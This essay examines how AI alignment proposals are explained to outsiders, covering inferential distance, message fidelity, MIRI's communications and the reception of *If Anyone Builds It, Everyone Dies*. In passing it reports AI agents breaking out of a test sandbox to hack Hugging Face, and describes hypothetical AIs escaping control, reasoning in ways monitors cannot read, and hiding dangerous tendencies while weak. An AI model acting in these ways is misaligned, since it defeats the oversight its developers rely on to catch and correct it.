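# Explaining AI Alignment Proposals to Non-Specialists: Summaries, Use Cases and Oversimplification

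## Alignment proposals and the people they are explained to

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. When a present-day chatbot misbehaves, engineers can retrain it. The ideas that organisations have struggled to explain mostly concern superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. This case is harder because the designers might not notice a mistake in the system's goals, or might notice it too late to correct.

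An alignment proposal is a suggested goal, method or research programme for achieving alignment, often made before anyone can build it. Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004, is an ideal for what a superintelligence should aim at. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is a method in which two AI systems argue a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Eliciting latent knowledge, which the Alignment Research Center posed in 2021, is the problem of how to get a trained model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. A newcomer who hears "alignment proposal" will probably picture something close to a blueprint, though nobody offered any of these as one.

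### Why the ideas are hard to convey

For most of the field's history, people explaining the alignment of superintelligence had nothing to point to in the way that someone explaining a vaccine can point to patients. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit and one of the oldest organisations in the field, gave this as a reason not to concentrate on demonstrations. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) wrote that a demo can't really show the most worrying capabilities, and that by the time one can, it will be too late.

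Explainers now have more to work with, including a real event with a date. On *Do not accept*, the website of a public campaign that MIRI launched in late 2026, the first exhibit is a news report from that August about a test at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to seal off about 1,200 AI agents from each other and from the internet. Around 700 of them took part in hacking Hugging Face, which stores and shares AI models for other developers, and ran their own code on Hugging Face's machines. But these agents were not superintelligent, so readers still need an argument to get from this event to the conclusion about superintelligence.

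Most parts of the argument are new to a non-specialist. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), MIRI's introduction for newcomers, lists five key points: AI progress has no ceiling at the human level; a superintelligence would very likely behave as if it had goals; those goals would very likely be wrong; building such a system with wrong goals would be lethal; and a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. If a reader gives each of the first four points an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If one badly explained point gets 50% instead, the total falls to about 26%. These numbers are made up, but they show how much one weak step can damage an otherwise clear summary.

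Even well-read outsiders can end up with a different argument from the one its proponents hold. A sceptic who commented under the communications strategy restated MIRI's case in four steps and expected MIRI to object to the details. One step was that an AI would rapidly improve itself until it could do almost anything physically possible. Rapid self-improvement does not appear in the five key points that Bensinger and colleagues published the following year. The commenter blamed MIRI's informal style and its reliance on analogy and metaphor. He may also have absorbed older versions of the argument, in which self-improvement played a larger part.

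Much of the vocabulary also consists of ordinary words used in special senses. A "goal" can simply be the outcome that a machine's behaviour tends to bring about, even if the machine does not feel or wish for anything. Yudkowsky first called alignment "the Friendly AI problem", which suggests to an outsider that the problem is making AI polite. In *AI Safety, Explained*, the critic Émile Torres (2026) warns that "AI safety", a broader term, is not what readers think, however good the word "safety" sounds.

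The word "superintelligence" also causes trouble. In *rcc's Shortform*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) pointed out that MIRI's campaign never defines it, on film or on the website. rcc guessed that many viewers would confuse it with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI in general. Another user, Caleb Biddulph, replied that "artificial superintelligence" is fairly self-explanatory. He may be right, but people who have known a term for years are badly placed to judge whether newcomers will understand it.

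Proponents may offer a claim as an ideal, a conjecture, a thought experiment, a plan or a tested result. This status is perhaps the easiest thing to lose in a summary, because it often depends on one verb. "A system that would do this, if anyone knew how to build it" is longer than "a system that does this", and an editor looking for cuts will consider the extra words first.

### Inferential distance and the illusion of transparency

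In October 2007 Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts about why explanations fail, and people who work on alignment still use their vocabulary. One term is inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a reader already accepts and the idea being explained. *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist finds this argument powerful, having learned a history from Newton to Einstein in which simple theories repeatedly succeeded. Most people haven't learned that history, so they find the remark mildly interesting but not decisive. The biologist never thinks to state the premise that simplicity counts heavily in a theory's favour, and decides that the listeners are idiots, while they decide that the biologist is arrogant.

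Yudkowsky argues that explainers take one step back when they need to take two or more. He recommends that they start from something the audience already accepts and never put more weight on a claim than they have so far justified to the audience. He adds that telling listeners they are a dozen steps behind doesn't help, because it sounds condescending. He suggests that explainers make this mistake because humans evolved in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, where everybody shared the same background knowledge and a speaker rarely had to introduce two new concepts at once. He gives no data for this explanation, but his practical advice doesn't depend on it.

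People who work on alignment may find it too basic to mention that a very intelligent system could have worthless or harmful goals. MIRI (2024), in its mission and strategy update, recounts that its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky, now the field's best-known pessimist, gave up that assumption only after looking into the problem, and the institute changed course around 2003. A non-specialist who assumes that a more intelligent machine would be more moral is making the same mistake he did, and deserves more than a sentence of explanation.

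The illusion of transparency is the tendency to overestimate how well one's words have conveyed one's meaning. A sentence looks clear to its writer because the writer already knows what it means. Yudkowsky's *Illusion of Transparency* (2007) draws on experiments by the psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues. Keysar and Bridget Bly told one group that "the goose hangs high", an obsolete idiom, meant that the future looks good, and told another group that it meant the future looks gloomy. Each group expected an uninformed listener to guess the meaning it had been taught.

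Keysar and Anne Henly measured the size of the error. They gave speakers ambiguous sentences, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", along with a picture that showed which meaning to get across. Speakers thought listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but listeners had understood only 61% of the time. Most of the mistakes were overestimates. Speakers believed they had been understood in 46% of the cases where listeners had misunderstood, but suspected a misunderstanding in only 12% of the cases where there was none. The overall gap of 11 points isn't enormous, but these were single everyday sentences, and the gap would probably be larger for a page of technical ideas.

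The two problems need different fixes. A writer can close an inferential distance by adding the missing steps. Rereading the draft does little to correct the illusion of transparency, because the writer already knows what the text is meant to say. Someone else has to read it and report what they understood.

### The organisations doing the explaining

A few organisations wrote or paid for many of the best-known attempts to explain alignment to outsiders. Yudkowsky founded the oldest, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It became MIRI in 2013, according to its website. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, in 2005, and it closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought alignment to general readers. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research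 Center in 2021, after leaving OpenAI, to do theoretical research on alignment.

The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, does research and writes for outsiders. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter* carries the note "No technical background required".

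Open Philanthropy has funded a good deal of work in the field. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It started funding AI safety in 2015. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

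Readers need to know when a MIRI publication was written to make sense of it, because the institute has changed both its work and its audience. For about two decades it mainly did technical research or tried to build a community that would, and it wrote for people who might join in. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the research push of the previous few years had "largely failed". After the release of ChatGPT set off a public discussion of extinction risk, policymakers and the public responded more reasonably than MIRI had expected, and during 2023 the institute began to prioritize policy and communications over research.

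MIRI took a little longer to change how it introduced itself. In November 2023, Malo Bourgon, by then its chief executive, told a forum of US senators that MIRI studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe (Bourgon, 2023, *Written statement*). Five months later, MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named "broad public communication and policy change" as the new top priority. In May, its communications strategy gave the objective as persuading the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

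MIRI says that its priority is still to "inform the world about the situation and what needs to be done". It believes that AI development should stop altogether until someone has solved the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares made this case in a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced a news channel that also covers jobs, robots and privacy, in the hope that readers who come for those subjects will stay for the long-term risks. MIRI continues to do some technical alignment research on a small scale. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) projected spending about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, which includes most of its governance work.

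Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. In a footnote to the January 2024 update, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was still the institute's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She thought government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies lacked technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, and that philosophical arguments for the public were less urgent. Much of this disagreement is about who has to understand the problem before anything changes.

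### What each audience has to decide

Audiences differ in how much they know, but it is probably more useful to sort them by the decision in front of them.

Donors decide whether to fund the work, and Coefficient Giving reports that they often say they don't give more because they lack confidence in their ability to find outstanding opportunities. Its own staff compare causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much additional funding would help. For goals such as lowering the probability of a catastrophe, they find formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants less useful, and rely on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. So a donor can accept everything in an explanation of superintelligence and still have no reason to fund one group over another. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) on the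 Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over the alternatives.

Someone deciding whether to spend years on alignment research needs a statement of the problem precise enough to work from and some reason to think that progress is possible. A message for officials can undermine the second, since MIRI's case for a halt relies on the judgement that the field won't solve alignment in time. One reader of the January 2024 update objected that only 10 to 20 people, many of them with similar assumptions, had ever tried original approaches, which is thin evidence that the task is hopeless. The reader also worried that the gloom would put off people who might otherwise try. MIRI still wanted technical readers even as it turned to the public. It described discussion with them as a way of putting itself on trial, because only they could hold it to a high standard.

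Journalists decide what to report and officials decide what to do, but both also pass ideas on, so fidelity (how much of an idea's content, qualifications and status survives the retelling) matters a great deal when explaining proposals to them. Many start out knowing very little. In *The current bottleneck is political will*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, one advocate recalls that the median meeting with a senior policymaker began below the lowest level on the advocate's own scale. Other officials know the jargon but not necessarily the argument behind it. Bourgon recounts that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened the 2023 forum by asking those present for their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI leading to a doomsday scenario. Officials can compare such numbers and reporters can print them, but the premises behind them are left out.

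A member of the public decides what to believe, and perhaps whether to sign something. For this audience, rcc's second complaint about MIRI's campaign film was that it stirs up feeling about human extinction, which people already think is bad, and then asks viewers to oppose superintelligence without connecting the two. Biddulph answered that films like *The Terminator* have already made the connection, and that many people respond better when the emotion comes first and the arguments later. A third user, Seth Herd, thought any advertising was better than none, since silence suggests that few people really care. Nobody in the exchange cited evidence from viewers. Less than a year earlier, MIRI had said it still needed to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication work.

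## Choosing the length: what survives at each size of audience

When advocates argue about how short a message can be, they tend to cite one of two blog posts. Kerry Vaughan wrote one in 2017 for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, wrote the other in 2019. Neither post is mainly about AI, but many people who explain alignment belong to the same communities.

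### The fidelity model

*The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) starts with the telephone game, in which a message changes as children whisper it down a line. More of the message would survive if the children wrote it down, and all of it would if they forwarded an email. Vaughan thinks the danger for complicated ideas is slightly different, because the audience hears the words correctly but the speaker has already removed the context and qualifications to make the ideas fit.

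Vaughan judges a way of spreading ideas by four components:

- Breadth: the number of ideas that the format has room for
- Depth: how fully it can treat each idea, qualifications included
- Environment: whether the setting makes it easy for people to change their minds
- Feedback: whether the speaker can correct the message after seeing how people take it

A long private conversation or a conference lasting several days does well on all four, while a heated political argument on Twitter fails on all of them.

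The main example is "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The full idea depends on who would otherwise have taken the job, what the donor is unusually good at, and what skills the job builds for later. One philosopher wrote a 15-page journal article about it, and someone else wrote a 100-page master's thesis. Its promoters then gave interviews, and one of the resulting headlines was "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan concedes that such articles probably reached many orders of magnitude more people than the journal article.

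Vaughan's case against taking the larger audience relies on a model by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, which separates how much people know about an idea from how favourably they feel about it. If many people would like the full idea but dislike the headline, showing them the headline first loses some of them. The movement then grows faster this year but lowers the number of people who could ever join. For this reason, the Centre for Effective Altruism moved away from the mass media and towards books, podcasts, conferences and local groups. Its later summary in *Models of Community Building* is a bit softer. The Centre still prefers personal contact and detailed research pieces, but also encourages people to think about how to keep the nuance on any platform they use.

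The argument assumes that many people would like the idea if they understood it, and that a bad first impression lasts. Vaughan offers anecdotes for both. In *Revisiting EA's media policy*, Arepo (2022) complained that nobody had collected better evidence after five years, and gave the philosopher Peter Singer's argument for animal welfare as a counterexample. It turned into the animal rights movement and was diluted by people who merely eat less meat. Both outcomes are failures by the standard of fidelity, yet Arepo thinks both have been very good for animals.

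Arepo's other main objection is that if supporters won't talk to journalists, detractors will. A journalist from *The Economist* once asked to visit a hotel in Blackpool that housed people from the movement. Arepo invited him but then, on a friend's advice, asked him not to come. He came anyway, and the hotel turned him away at the door. He still published the article, and in its last paragraph he quoted a neighbouring hotelier who called the residents "noisy fuckers" and noted that no resident was keen to talk.

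In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended avoiding journalists. He said that almost everyone he knew who had given an interview about the community in the previous ten years regretted it, because the journalist had twisted their words and they couldn't correct the record. Other commenters had given interviews and were happy with the results. One vaguely remembered a survey, which they couldn't find again, in which people who had been in the news rated about 20% of the coverage as substantially accurate, 60% as right in outline with minor errors, and 20% as badly wrong. John Maxwell pointed out that none of this settles whether to give interviews, because an interviewee who finds an article inaccurate can't compare it with the one the journalist would have written without the interview. He proposed, half joking, that people flip a coin to decide which requests to accept.

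Social media raises a similar problem. A campaigner who has advised politicians on using social media accepts the fidelity model but still thinks organisations should post, because otherwise strangers will learn about them from people who half understood them. A short thread can also reach people who would never have opened the journal article, and some of them will follow the link. But the posts that spread furthest often reduce an idea to its most provocative version, and an organisation can't prevent that by writing a careful original.

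Vaughan later added a point missing from the 2017 post, that some misunderstandings do more harm than others. The idea of giving to more effective charities seemed fairly safe to spread widely, because it is close to what people already believe and earlier attempts had caused no particular trouble. Ideas about alignment are further from what people already believe, so they are probably not as safe to spread. The difference in harm can still help a writer choose between two imperfect versions. For example, it is worse for a reader to think that engineers have solved alignment because chatbots are polite than to think that a superintelligence would be dangerous because it would hate people. A reader with the second belief has the mechanism wrong but may still support sensible precautions.

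### About five words

Raymond Arnold's *You Get About Five Words* (2019) argues that the more people you want to coordinate, the less information you can count on all of them having taken in.

| People to coordinate | What they will all take in, according to Arnold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 million words of conversation over a year |
| 10 | 200,000 words, or "a couple books" |
| 100 | several blog posts, perhaps adding up to one book if they like reading |
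| 1,000 | one blog post |
| Thousands | about five words |

The first figure is correct. At 100 words a minute for three hours a day, a person speaks 18,000 words a day and reaches 4.3 million in about 240 working days. The second is slightly off, because Arnold counts 50,000 words to a book, which makes 200,000 words four books rather than a couple. He gives no calculations for the smaller figures. The last step has the least support, and if a blog post has 1,500 words, it is also the steepest drop in the table, cutting the budget by a factor of 300.

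Arnold admitted at the top of the post that all the numbers were "made up and/or sketchily sourced", and asked readers to take them seriously but not literally. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post for LessWrong's annual look back at its best writing, pointed out that the title includes the number, which is the easiest thing to remember, but not the warning. He agreed that a larger audience gets a simpler message, since the additional people are less willing to work at understanding and can't ask questions. But he wanted to know why the number was five, whether "about" allowed for a factor of two or of a hundred, and whether the limit applied to hundreds of people or to millions.

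In his reply, *You get about how many words exactly* (2026), Arnold guesses that an unmotivated reader gives you one moment of attention and can take in only what fits in working memory, about four to seven items. Filan objected that one item can be much bigger than one word. Arnold agreed, but questioned his agreement in a footnote, since people can only pass an idea on in words that others already know. He says he is more confident in the practical lesson than in the mechanism, which seems right, as he hasn't really established the mechanism.

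One of his new examples is about alignment. Someone says "ML-based superintelligence would kill everyone" (ML is machine learning, the technique behind current AI). Others shorten this to "AI will kill us", and then to "AI doom". The first cut loses most of what matters. It changes "superintelligence" to "AI" and "would" to "will", which turns a conditional claim about a particular kind of machine into a prediction about AI in general. People make the second cut to leave room for a thought of their own, such as that AI doom is a distraction, or a reason to vote for somebody.

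His budget applies to coordination, where everyone in a group has to share the same idea to act on it. A donor who decides alone can read forty pages, even if many other people have read only the headline. So an explainer who quotes "five words" at a donor or a prospective researcher is misusing the rule. The rule fits a public campaign much better, because a campaign needs very many people to want the same thing at once.

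Arnold wrote the post with a particular failure in mind. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had said that effective altruism was "talent constrained", meaning that it needed certain rare skills more than money. Although the original article was fairly nuanced, many readers concluded that if they were reasonably talented, one of the movement's organisations would hire them, and they were upset when none did. Arnold advises writers to include the nuance, but also to choose an idea that is still useful, or at least harmless, when people remember only the title.

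Ben Hoffman, another LessWrong writer, thought the post implied that everyone should organise around simpler slogans. As Arnold records in *Partial summary of debate with Benquo and Jessicata* (2019), Hoffman preferred to conclude that "we should scale up more carefully" and never compromise on certain kinds of quality. If ten people can share four books' worth of understanding and ten thousand can't, a group could stay small for longer, or admit people only as fast as it can teach them. Arnold answered that this was close to what he had meant.

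For people explaining superintelligence, though, slow growth is a bigger problem the less time they think is left. Elected governments are unlikely to agree to the halt that MIRI wants unless many people want it too. People who expect superintelligence within a few years can't wait for a well-taught movement to grow, so they have much more reason to accept a slogan that will be misread than people who expect it in several decades and can wait.

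Another participant in the debate suggested dividing the work between movement leaders and intellectuals. The leader of a mass movement has to simplify for people who won't read more, and so is responsible for the effects of the five-word version of the manifesto. An intellectual has to get the theory right and explain it clearly to anyone who has the time, which is hard enough without having to foresee every careless reading. This is probably the best defence of putting accuracy first, but it works less well for MIRI, where the same two men have done much of the theory and have also written the slogan.

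### A short text backed by longer ones

Most organisations write several versions: a short text for everyone, a longer one for those who want more, and a full treatment for the few who want to check the argument. Arnold similarly says that you can use your five words to persuade people to read further, as in "Read the Bible, it'll change your life".

The short version of an explanation can either advertise the longer one or give a complete argument to readers who will never open anything else. An advertisement succeeds if people click, even if they would have learned nothing by stopping there, so it can leave out a premise. If the short version is meant to be complete, leaving out a premise makes the argument invalid, and putting the premise on a website doesn't fix this for readers who never visit it.

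### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published in September 2025, has more layers than almost any other explanation of alignment, and plenty of people have criticised it in public. The top layer is the title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which at six words is almost exactly on Arnold's budget. It keeps the "if", which "AI doom" loses. The title abbreviates a 36-word sentence, quoted in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, which claims that everyone will die if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and the present understanding of AI. Someone who accepts the long sentence can hope that better techniques will one day make superintelligence safe, but the title leaves out the condition that allows this.

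Even experts read the word "it" differently. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), where he explained that "it" means a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. The 36-word sentence uses "it" more broadly, for any superintelligence that people build by roughly current methods. On that broader reading, the title itself is the disputed claim. On Harms's reading, the title is nearly true by definition, and the dispute is over whether current methods would produce the kind of superintelligence he describes.

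The book expands on its title, and a large online supplement, assembled by MIRI's communications team, expands on the book. QR codes at the end of each chapter link to the supplement. According to *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book "to stand on its own" and to contain the whole core argument. They intend the supplement for readers with a particular question or objection, and don't expect anyone to read it from end to end.

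Each page of the supplement opens with a list of questions that it skips because the book answers them. *Resources for Chapter 1* lists what intelligence is, whether machines can become smarter than humans, and whether there is a practical ceiling. *Resources for Chapter 2* lists how companies "grow" an AI instead of designing it, which includes gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model in small steps to improve its output. *Resources for Chapter 6* lists how an AI could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer.

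The online supplement covers the technologies that an advanced AI might realistically develop, the difficulty of containing such an AI or keeping up with it, and the conduct of the AI companies. *Resources for Chapter 12* also addresses the objection that nobody will ever be able to prove a superintelligence safe, so humanity must accept some risk. Roughly, the book answers the questions that would stop a newcomer from following the argument and leaves those that only some readers will think of to the supplement. Other explainers could sensibly copy this rule.

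The middle of the book is a story about Sable, an AI that a fictional company called Galvanic builds and loses control of. *Resources for Part II* says that the story isn't a prediction, that a longer book would have explored several scenarios, and that readers shouldn't fixate on one narrative. Because the limit on length left room for only one detailed story, readers can easily take it for a forecast despite this disclaimer, whereas three or four different stories would have looked like illustrations.

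### What the reviewers found missing

Friendly readers mostly praised the book's accessibility. *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) called it "by far the best explainer" of existential risk from AI that its writer had read, and described it as measured, whereas Yudkowsky's earlier writing had struck some people as arrogant. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommended the book to general readers but said they were less certain of its thesis than its authors. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose review appears in Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), thought the book was deeply flawed but that much of it was worth heeding.

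In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier shares the general concern about superintelligence but rejects the idea that anything which makes people worry about AI is good enough. She thinks that "details matter", because slightly different stories about how AI takes over call for very different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier argues that this rule makes sense only if the danger comes from a single superintelligence that other systems can't watch or counter, and that can improve its own code so much that the amount of hardware hardly matters. Yudkowsky and Soares give these premises little attention.

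Collier's main example is fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump from below human level to far above it. If progress is gradual, engineers can learn from weaker systems and get more than one try. The authors say humanity gets only one, but by Collier's count they give fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and no defence. They spend whole chapters on what a superintelligence would want. For her, at least, this shorter version of the argument did not do what its authors intended. She advises newcomers to skip the book and read Yudkowsky's old blog posts, which are long and sometimes off-putting but contain "the real argument".

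Other critics found so many parables that they couldn't pick out the premises to answer them. A reviewer for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, acknowledged the extensive online resources but still thought the thesis was unproven, because the authors hadn't settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives.

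Yudkowsky replied to Collier that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, which is consistent with the five key points of *The Problem*. Under Harms's post, Collier agreed that she had been inaccurate in writing as if the book required an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself at ever greater speed. She still held that the book's argument needs some kind of radical break between the first dangerous system and everything before it. Without one, she argued, the book shows only that everyone might die, which is less than its title claims.

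They then argued about what happens in the story. Collier described Sable as waking up overnight with a completely new ability and desire to escape. A commenter replied with a quote from the book: "Are Sable's new thoughts unprecedented? Not really." Collier had also written that Sable develops its own non-human language for reasoning, but in the story its engineers built it to reason that way. A second commenter agreed that she was wrong about this but thought her point still held, because Sable's thinking later changes into something that Galvanic's alarms can't read. If a professional reviewer and the book's defenders can't agree on whether the story contains a sudden jump, ordinary readers will probably disagree about it too.

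Even an AI that starts out with acceptable goals might change them as it learns to think better, and this doesn't require an intelligence explosion. One defender of the book pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares mention this problem in print, mostly through an analogy, and discuss it more fully in the online supplement. This defends their thinking better than their explanation. They had said that the book contains the entire core argument, so a step that closes a gap in that argument belonged in the book.

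In his comments on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill worried about what readers would remember, and gave two summaries he had asked a language model to write. The first, of what the book's authors argue, mentions a treaty, monitored computing power and, "if necessary", neutralising rogue data centres. The second, of what readers will think they argue, describes a "shut-it-all-down-now" manifesto in which governments must ban frontier AI and be ready to sabotage or bomb data centres. The second summary makes the last resort central, which is a very plausible way for a message to be misunderstood, but it is a model's guess made without input from any reader.

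MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover somewhere between 1% and 40%, and wants people to hear that many different measures would each help a little. That message is more complicated than the book's title and would be hard to fit into six words. Some of the book's defenders say that critics like him misread it, because its authors argue that everyone would die, but not that readers should be more than 90% confident of it. The distinction is real, but few people will notice it in a book with that title. The Argument, a magazine, began its review by saying that the only question that matters is whether the central claim is correct.

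### A shorter layer, and a list of what changed

AI in Context, the video channel of 80,000 Hours, retold the Sable story and the book's core arguments in a 40-minute video. It also published *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gives the reason for each of eight changes and quotes the book with page numbers. This is close to a claim list, which marks each of the original's claims as kept, changed or dropped. Very few people who shorten alignment arguments publish one.

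Some changes only save time, such as removing the human-like long-term memory that Sable has in the book. Others bring Sable closer to the models that companies already sell. In the book, Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of words and can think as one mind across 200,000 chips, while in the video it reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies. The makers say they have nothing against the book's choices, but wanted to show that a more capable version of existing technology might be enough.

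That matters for Collier's complaint, because the new techniques were a large part of why the story looked to her like a sudden break. So on this point the shorter version may be easier to defend than the longer one, even though it is less faithful. The page for the video is also titled with a question, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, and links to the supplement, several critiques of the book, and *The Problem*. Someone who follows those links will find the disagreement much sooner than someone who buys the book.

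### Do readers go on to the longer text?

The arrangement assumes that some readers of the short layer go on to the next one. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI reports that the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, that the authors' interviews drew millions of views, and that several members of Congress said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. But MIRI doesn't report how many readers opened the supplement, how long they stayed, or whether they found the answer they wanted, and a year later there still seems to be no public figure. The QR codes would make a rough count fairly easy.

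Other organisations have acted as if readers do move on. The Center for AI Safety made a page for people who had finished the book, offering a summary, a newsletter and its own textbook. For 2026, MIRI planned to write less new material and help other people use its existing work for their own audiences. This makes the missing numbers on how many readers move on more important, because MIRI will have less control over the short versions and will rely more on readers finding the long ones. Until someone publishes those numbers, it is safer to write each layer as if most of its readers will stop there.

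### Choosing a length

Starting with the reader's decision can help an explainer more than starting with a word count. It helps to state the decision as an action the reader could take or decline, such as signing a statement or voting for a bill. "Understanding AI risk" isn't a decision, and any length will seem too short for it.

The next step is to list the claims that the decision depends on. A claim belongs on the list if a reasonable person who rejected it might decide differently. If a campaign asks people to agree that extinction from AI deserves the same priority as pandemics, they need to believe that the risk is serious and that somebody could reduce it. They can agree without having a view on fast takeoff. An official deciding whether to monitor everyone with more than eight powerful chips does need a view on it, along with reasons to think that a small amount of hardware could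 be dangerous and that humanity won't get a second try. The list should also show how certain each claim is, since "might" and "will" can support different laws.

The right form is the shortest one that includes everything on the list. A single sentence may be enough for the campaign, but the official needs at least a few pages. A slogan would be a mistake even if the official had time for nothing else. If two forms both include the whole list, the writer can use Vaughan's later point to decide between them and choose the one whose most likely misreading does less damage.

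Sometimes even the shortest adequate version is longer than the reader will tolerate. Writers usually respond by cutting a premise and hoping nobody notices, which is more or less what Collier accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of doing. It is better to ask the reader for a smaller decision. An official with five minutes can't responsibly decide on a treaty, but one or two claims are enough to decide whether to send an adviser to a longer briefing.

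## Writing an executive summary

An executive summary is one or two pages long and should be enough for a reader who will read nothing else. Organisations rarely show how they wrote theirs, but in 2014 Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician at the Future of Humanity Institute, posted two drafts of an executive summary on LessWrong and asked for criticism.

MIRI had recently published Armstrong's 50-page booklet *Smarter Than Us* (2014), which argues that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Many people wanted something shorter, for example to hand to journalists, so Armstrong wrote *AI risk, executive summary*, a two-page text of roughly 1,100 words, preceded by seven bullet points totaling 86 words. He wanted comments on whether he had misstated the two institutes' position or used rhetoric that wouldn't work, not on whether the arguments were wrong.

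### The argument and its qualifiers

The two-page text compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains aren't much bigger, but the difference has given people so much power that the survival of many other species now depends on human decisions. An AI might gain a similar advantage over humans. Computers that reach human level at a task, such as chess, tend to surpass it soon afterwards. An AI made of software could also copy itself as often as it needed. It could then get rich on the stock market, hack most of the world's computers, or run economies so well that people came to depend on it.

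Armstrong then imagines a spam filter that becomes intelligent. With enough power, it could reduce spam by having all spammers, or even everyone, killed. People who ask for less spam also mean "and don't kill everyone in the world", but they would have to write that into the program, along with every other limit they take for granted. An AI with dangerous goals would behave well as long as people could still turn it off.

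A list of this text's claims needs a column for qualifiers, because a claim may no longer be true if the summary leaves them out.

| Claim in the two-page text | Armstrong's qualifier | What happens in the seven bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme intelligence would make an AI powerful and therefore dangerous | None | Changed: the risks are "strongly tied" to intelligence |
| Future AIs could match and then exceed human intelligence | "Great uncertainties over the timeline" | Dropped as a separate step, with the uncertainty |
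| Such an AI would be smart and powerful | "Reasons to suspect" | Kept, and "would be" becomes "could become" |
| Most goals are dangerous in a powerful AI | "Most" | Kept |
| Programmers would have to spell out every limit that an order implies | This "may" require a solution to human value, which philosophers have sought for millennia | Changed: programming safe motivations is "very challenging" |
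| The AI could understand what people meant and still not act on it | "May" | Changed: intelligence is no "guarantee" of a safe interpretation |
| The AI would hide its dangerous tendencies | "As long as it is weak" | Changed: it "will" want to seem safe in "any controlled training setting" |
| The risk is too probable to dismiss | "Not certain" that AIs could become so powerful, or that a powerful AI would be dangerous | Dropped |
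| AI safety needs much more work | Some people are already working on it | Kept without the qualifier |

The bullets leave out most of the reasons, which is hard to avoid in 86 words. Omitting "not certain" is more serious, because apart from "reasons to suspect" and "could" in the bullet about power, the bullets barely indicate how sure Armstrong was.

Qualifiers can also disappear within the full text. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, under *Smarter Than Us Quotes*, Armstrong writes that an AI with any one of several skills at a superhuman level would "quite likely" come to dominate the world, and that an AI with such a skill at the human level would "likely" soon become superhuman. He concludes that once a computer has even one of these skills, AIs or people empowered by them "will" dominate. If each "likely" means 80%, the conclusion has a probability of only 64%. Anyone who summarised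 the booklet by copying its conclusions would have repeated the overstatement without noticing it.

### What readers told him to change

One reader warned that journalists would get their impression from the bullets and probably ignore the rest. The reader thought the argument had to fit into a 30-second pitch, and that two pages were 1.75 pages too long. The seven bullets take about 34 seconds to read aloud at 150 words a minute, so Armstrong already had something close to that pitch. But if the reader was right about journalists, the bullets were in effect the executive summary, and few journalists would see Armstrong's plainest statement of uncertainty because he had put it outside them.

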